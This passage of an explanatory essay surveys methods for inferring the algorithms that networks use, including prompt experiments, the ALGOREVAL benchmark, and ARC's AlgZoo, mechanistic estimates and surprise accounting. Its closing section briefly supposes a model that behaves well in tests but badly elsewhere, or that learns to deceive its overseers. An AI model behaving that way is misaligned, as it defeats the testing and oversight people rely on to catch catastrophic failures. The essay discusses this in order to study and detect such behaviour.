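The last two calculations have the same number of operations. In (3 + 5) × (2 + 4), a model can do both additions at once, but in ((3 + 5) × 2) + 4, each operation after the first needs the result of the one before. If a model's accuracy falls as depth increases and size stays the same, it may be running out of sequential steps. Many tests of length generalisation can't show this because they only make the numbers longer, and 3,141 + 5,926 has the same diagram as 3 + 5.

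The paper also defines algorithmic generalisation. Researchers train a model *M* on one set of problems and test it on another. Every basic element and operation in the test must also appear in training, so that only the combinations are new. The model generalises if

*P*(*M*(*x*) = right answer) > 1 − *ε*

for problems *x* from the test set, where *ε* is a small error rate. In the strong form, this has to hold however the researchers divide the problems between training and testing, as long as they follow the rule about elements and operations.

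A model that passes doesn't necessarily follow the steps in the diagram. For example, *x*² + 2*x* + 1 has a depth of 3, but it equals (*x* + 1)(*x* + 1), which has a depth of 2. The problem would therefore be easier for a model that factorises first than its written form suggests. The diagrams also leave out the carrying that people do when they add long numbers. But the diagrams do give researchers a specific hypothesis to test. The paper suggests testing it partly by comparing a network's attention weights with the connections in the diagram.

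Large language models are harder to test this way because outsiders rarely know what was in their training data, and a model with a calculator can avoid doing the arithmetic itself. The paper suggests replacing numbers with variables and asking, for instance, whether two algebraic expressions are always equal. Researchers can make such questions as deep as they like.

### Changing a familiar task

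Another approach is to alter a task the model has probably seen many times. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns "cat" into "fdw". Someone who counts along the alphabet can use any shift. McCoy and colleagues (2024) found that a language model did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with others. The model could also decode a cipher that it had trouble encoding.

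These results are evidence against the idea that the model relied on one general counting procedure, but they don't establish what it did instead. It might have memorised separate letter tables for the common shifts, or had a general procedure that worked reliably only on familiar material.

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) use this example to argue that experiments with prompts can tell us about algorithms. They think these experiments work best at Marr's computational level, where they show what a model can do and suggest why training gave it that ability, while mechanistic interpretability works best at the implementation level. They think both can contribute to the algorithmic level, where a well-designed set of prompts can show which representations and processes are plausible.

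Psychologists have long inferred mechanisms from behaviour, and earlier experiments on networks support doing the same with models. The state-tracking networks that Li and colleagues trained made different mistakes on long sequences depending on their mechanism. Researchers can also prompt models of any size, including ones whose weights the developer keeps private.

But Holtzman and Tan go too far when they say that interpretability has largely confirmed hypotheses researchers already had. Wang and colleagues started with a simple algorithm for choosing between two names, but when they looked inside GPT-2 small, they found that it mostly ruled out a position rather than a name. Holtzman and Tan also accept that looking inside a model is better for distinguishing similar procedures, such as the Clock and the Pizza.

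Shah and colleagues warn that small changes in wording can change a model's performance, and that a model may simply tend to answer "yes". Holtzman and Tan think this sensitivity to wording makes prompting a more powerful scientific tool, because researchers can use it to find which factors influence the model. Both views can be right. A researcher who changes one detail on purpose and gets a different answer has learned that the detail matters, but if she changes several without noticing, she can't tell which one made the difference.

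### Knowing an algorithm and using it

Many tests ask a model to state or write an algorithm, which is different from using it. Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe column addition, but it used a different method to add 36 and 59.

Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, build this difference into their definition of understanding an algorithm. They assume that anyone who computes a function runs some internal algorithm, which may or may not be the one under discussion. They then test understanding at five levels. For Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division, the tasks look like this:

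| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Do the same for 462 and 948, showing each step |
| 3. Representation | Write a program that works for any two whole numbers |
| 4. Examples and explanation | Find the number below 55 that needs the most steps when paired with 55 |
| 5. Extrapolation and counterfactuals | Decide whether doubling the larger number always adds more divisions |

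To find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15, Euclid's algorithm divides 24 by 15, leaving 9, then 15 by 9, leaving 6, then 9 by 6, leaving 3. Since 3 divides 6 exactly, the answer is 3. A person could also get this answer by listing the divisors of both numbers, so a correct answer is weak evidence that they used Euclid's algorithm.

Reid and Vempala gave questions like these to students and to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models did better at writing code than at working through a moderately hard example, while the 23 students in the final analysis did the reverse. One likely reason for the models' result is that code for well-known algorithms is common in training data.

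Another task was to construct a network in which the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm would add exactly six routes. The algorithm finds the maximum flow from one point in a network to another by adding one route at a time. Six of the nine students described six parallel paths, and the other three didn't try. None of the models' networks needed six routes. These models are now old and the group of students was small, so the study provides little evidence about current abilities. It does show that a system can be good at writing an algorithm down and much worse at reasoning about what the algorithm does.

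Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, go further and treat writing a well-known algorithm as a test of memory. Their benchmark, ALGOREVAL, has 599 problems covering 77 algorithms and seven programming languages. Each prompt names the algorithm. For algorithms that work on graphs, the benchmark gives the graphs in up to four formats, such as a list of edges or a table showing which nodes connect.

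Of the 15 models tested, the 13 with openly available weights solved 41.2% of the problems on average. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, solved 88.0%, and the two worst solved 12.9%. Bigger models weren't reliably better. Changing a graph from a list of edges to a table could lower a model's score by more than ten percentage points, even though the algorithm was the same. The open models had at most 34 billion weights, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

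The scores also rest on little evidence for each problem, because a program passes if it gives the right output on one fixed input. It might still fail on an empty graph or one with disconnected parts. The prompt includes the test input, so a program could in principle pass by printing an answer the model had already computed.

Maveli and colleagues offer some evidence that the models recall algorithms without reproducing stored code. They compared different models' programs for the same problem. No two were identical, but 80% of the pairs they analysed used the same approach. They also timed ten models' programs for Prim's algorithm, which connects all the points in a graph using edges with the lowest total weight. As the graphs grew, four programs' running times increased at a rate similar to a fast reference program's, and the other six at a rate similar to a slower one's.

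Pylyshyn would recognise this use of timing, but the timing identifies the algorithm in the program, which anyone can read. Maveli and colleagues acknowledge that outputs alone can't be used to tell whether a solution was recalled or worked out. They say that separating the two cleanly would require either tracing which training examples influenced the code, or finding tests on which recalled and newly worked-out programs would behave differently.

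Even a perfect score on ALGOREVAL wouldn't show how a model finds a route when someone gives it a map and asks for an immediate answer. If the model writes and runs a program, that program is the procedure for that part of the task, but a model that answers in a single pass may do something quite different from the algorithm it could have written down.

### Explanations that compete with sampling

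Behavioural tests can narrow down which procedures a model might be using, and examining its internals can narrow them down further. Researchers still need a way to judge whether the resulting explanation is good enough. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, has proposed comparing explanations with ordinary testing. If an explanation captures why a model performs well, it should let researchers estimate how well the model performs.

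ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, sets out this standard and provides a collection of small networks to test it on. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from reasoning about the structure of the model. Sampling instead means running the model on some inputs and assuming that the rest are similar. A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. For example, if a model has ten possible answers, one could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights.

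To compare the two methods, ARC looks at their average squared error for a given amount of computation. For a random sample of *N* inputs, this is

average squared error = *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

where *p* is the model's true accuracy. If a model is right 95.3% of the time, an estimate from 1,000 inputs will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if it is at least this accurate and takes no more computation than running the model 1,000 times. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC averages the error over many versions of the model, made by adding noise to its weights or retraining it from different random starting conditions.

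ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given suitable advice about the model, a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes the general idea as bold, because it would imply that someone who knew how two chess-playing networks had been trained could estimate how often one would beat the other by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategies, without having them play.

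The word "mechanistic" doesn't yet have a clear definition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the rough rule that one must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Its example is estimating whether more numbers below 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each even case scores +1 and each odd case scores −1. If 1,000 numbers have a total score of 40, sampling gives an estimated average of 0.04, on the assumption that the rest are similar. A mechanistic estimate could start from a reason to expect an average of zero and treat each score as no evidence about the others. The estimate would then be 40/2³⁰, which is almost zero.

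That estimate could be badly wrong if the scores are related in a way nobody has noticed. ARC expects that in such cases there is a further argument that a researcher could supply as advice to correct the estimate.

### A network with ten weights

AlgZoo's networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest. The smallest of these that ARC explains in detail reads only two numbers, so it has to give the position of the smaller one. It has ten weights and two internal neurons, and it gets about one answer in 13,000 wrong.

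ARC also built a version by hand that never makes a mistake, which is a good place to start. Call its neurons *A* and *B*, and the two numbers *x*₀ and *x*₁. After the first number, *A* holds *x*₀ if it is positive, and *B* holds −*x*₀ if it is negative. The other neuron holds 0. After the second number,

*A* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₀)

*B* = max(0, *x*₀ − *x*₁)

The network gives the first position a score of *A* − *B* and the second position a score of *B* − *A*. When the input is 3 and then 5, *A* goes from 3 to 2 and *B* stays at 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network chooses the first position, which held the 3.

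The trained network's weights have the same signs as those in the handmade version, but different sizes. The second position's score minus the first position's score is

*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive. This difference should be positive when *x*₀ is larger and negative when *x*₁ is larger. The values of *a*₀ and *a*₁ depend on where the input lies on a graph of *x*₀ against *x*₁, which divides into six wedges that meet at the origin.

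In four of the wedges, *a*₀ and *a*₁ are unequal in a way that can't cause a mistake. In the other two, they need to be equal, but training left them different by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore gets the order wrong when the two numbers are almost the same. On the graph, these mistakes fill two thin slivers, which together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC chooses the inputs so that every direction from the origin is equally likely, and a full turn is 2π radians, so

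error rate ≈ (1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation takes only a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise. The calculation also shows which inputs cause mistakes. A developer who tested 1,000 random pairs would have about a 93% chance of seeing no errors.

ARC has a second measure, called surprise accounting, for deciding whether it fully understands a network. It counts everything in the explanation that would have been unlikely by chance, plus anything about the network's accuracy that the explanation leaves surprising. The unit is the bit, which is the surprise of a coin landing heads. The explanation of this network involves three kinds of check:

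- The signs of all ten weights, and whether four of the weights are larger than 1 in size, come to 14 bits.
- Which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger in each of four wedges comes to 4 bits.
- The close match between *a*₀ and *a*₁ in the other two wedges comes to about 22 bits.

The total is about 40 bits. ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if the surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation used to select the network, also measured in bits. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches that amount but has not measured it.

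Checking every wedge works only because there are few of them. The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so checking them all soon takes more computation than sampling. This method also accumulates more surprise than training could account for.

### Where the explanations run out

The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region separately. Their estimate was about as efficient as sampling, though they are less sure that it amounts to full understanding.

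They haven't managed this for a network with 432 weights and 16 neurons, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. But they do understand parts of it. Two neurons together keep track of the largest number so far. If the sequence begins 3, 7, 5, 9, they hold roughly these values:

| After reading | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
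| Neuron 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. Three more neurons compare the latest number with the largest so far, but two of them leave out one of the earlier numbers. This is useful because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest and the new maximum is the second-largest.

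ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand with 22 neurons, which is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in the handmade one. ARC also didn't account for its approximation errors, which grow as it describes more complicated neurons. So although its account of five neurons is sensible, ARC can't use it to work out why the trained network's accuracy is 95.3% rather than 80% or 99%.

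Many explanations of larger models have a similar gap. A list of recognisable operations can be true and still leave out most of what determines performance. ARC's standard reveals this gap even when people disagree about which explanations feel satisfying.

Others have since tried to explain the same network. Martin Keane reported in an online discussion of AlgZoo that the network was always right when he set every number except the two largest to zero, so its mistakes seem to depend on the smaller numbers. He describes its internal state as following a spiral in which the angle records a number's position. A smaller signal helps to separate cases where the largest number comes first from cases where the second-largest does.

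Disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced the network's accuracy, which suggests that the five neurons ARC explained are only a small part of the procedure. Keane said his early description was long and involved some hand-waving. He later calculated the network's final state more exactly, but wasn't sure he had followed ARC's brief. His work goes further into how the network represents the answer, which isn't the same as estimating how often the answer is right.

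### Random networks are easier

Mechanistic estimates have done much better on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reports that a mechanistic method called cumulant propagation estimates the expected loss of wide feedforward networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution, beginning with its mean and variance. The method starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any particular input through the network.

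This result is striking because sampling is the usual choice for such problems. But a random network has no learned algorithm to explain. Training adds structure that a method designed for random weights will miss, and ARC says matching sampling on most of its larger trained models, including the one with 432 weights, would be a major research breakthrough. The tasks in AlgZoo are easy for large language models, so ARC considers understanding these networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

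Someone who only wants to find particular faults in a language model doesn't have to accept ARC's standard, which is better suited to testing claims about why a model performs well in general. Tang and colleagues predicted new mistakes from a single operation, without estimating any model's overall accuracy.

Meeting the standard wouldn't always identify the algorithm, either. Column addition and counting up both always give the right answer, so an accuracy estimate of 100% fits either one. Researchers could make the test more demanding by estimating accuracy on chosen groups of inputs, such as pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of a dial, where the Clock and the Pizza should perform differently. ARC wants to estimate any quantity of interest, but says its approach may not count as interpretability, because it wants an automatic method and doesn't need people to follow the result.

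### Proofs and estimates

In 2024, Gross and colleagues used explanations of networks to prove that the networks' accuracy was at least a certain figure. Such a proof is stricter than an estimate because it has to cover every input, including those the explanation handles badly. If part of the explanation is only approximate, the proof has to allow for the worst error the approximation could hide, so the guaranteed figure may be well below the true accuracy.

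A mechanistic estimate can assume that small errors are unrelated and partly cancel out. This usually makes the estimate more accurate, but the assumption could be wrong. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, looked for such an estimate for a model trained to pick the largest of *k* whole numbers. The aim was to estimate the average probability that the model gives to the right answer, over all inputs with no repeated numbers. With five numbers between 1 and 100, there would be about nine billion such inputs, counting different orders separately.

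A proof that a model is right at least 60% of the time is of little use to a developer who already knows from testing that it is right about 95% of the time. But if a single failure would be disastrous, she may care more about a guarantee than about a close estimate of the average.

### Failures too rare to sample

ARC is mainly interested in failures that testing is unlikely to find. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion uses, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. A mechanistic estimate of the risk would be based on the model's structure, so it wouldn't require an observed failure.

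The ARC researcher describes how this might work for a powerful AI system. Developers would watch for new structure appearing in the weights during training and turn what they find into advice for the estimator. They would then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour and train the model to reduce it. The estimate would be especially valuable if a model behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere, because it wouldn't rely on good behaviour in tests as evidence about other situations.

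He thinks developers have to watch training because a finished model's algorithm might be hidden. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could, in a reasonable amount of time, learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless.

The plan also needs a description of the inputs that people will give the model. Developers can't work out from the weights how often users ask for help with homework, so they would have to learn that from data. The ARC researcher accepts this reliance on data because the world that produces the inputs hasn't been through training that might teach it to deceive the people studying it. But ARC has spent little time on this part of the problem.

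ARC also lacks a reliable way to turn learned structure into advice. The ARC researcher says the group doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type. He thinks good examples in simple settings would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them "will be a huge red flag".
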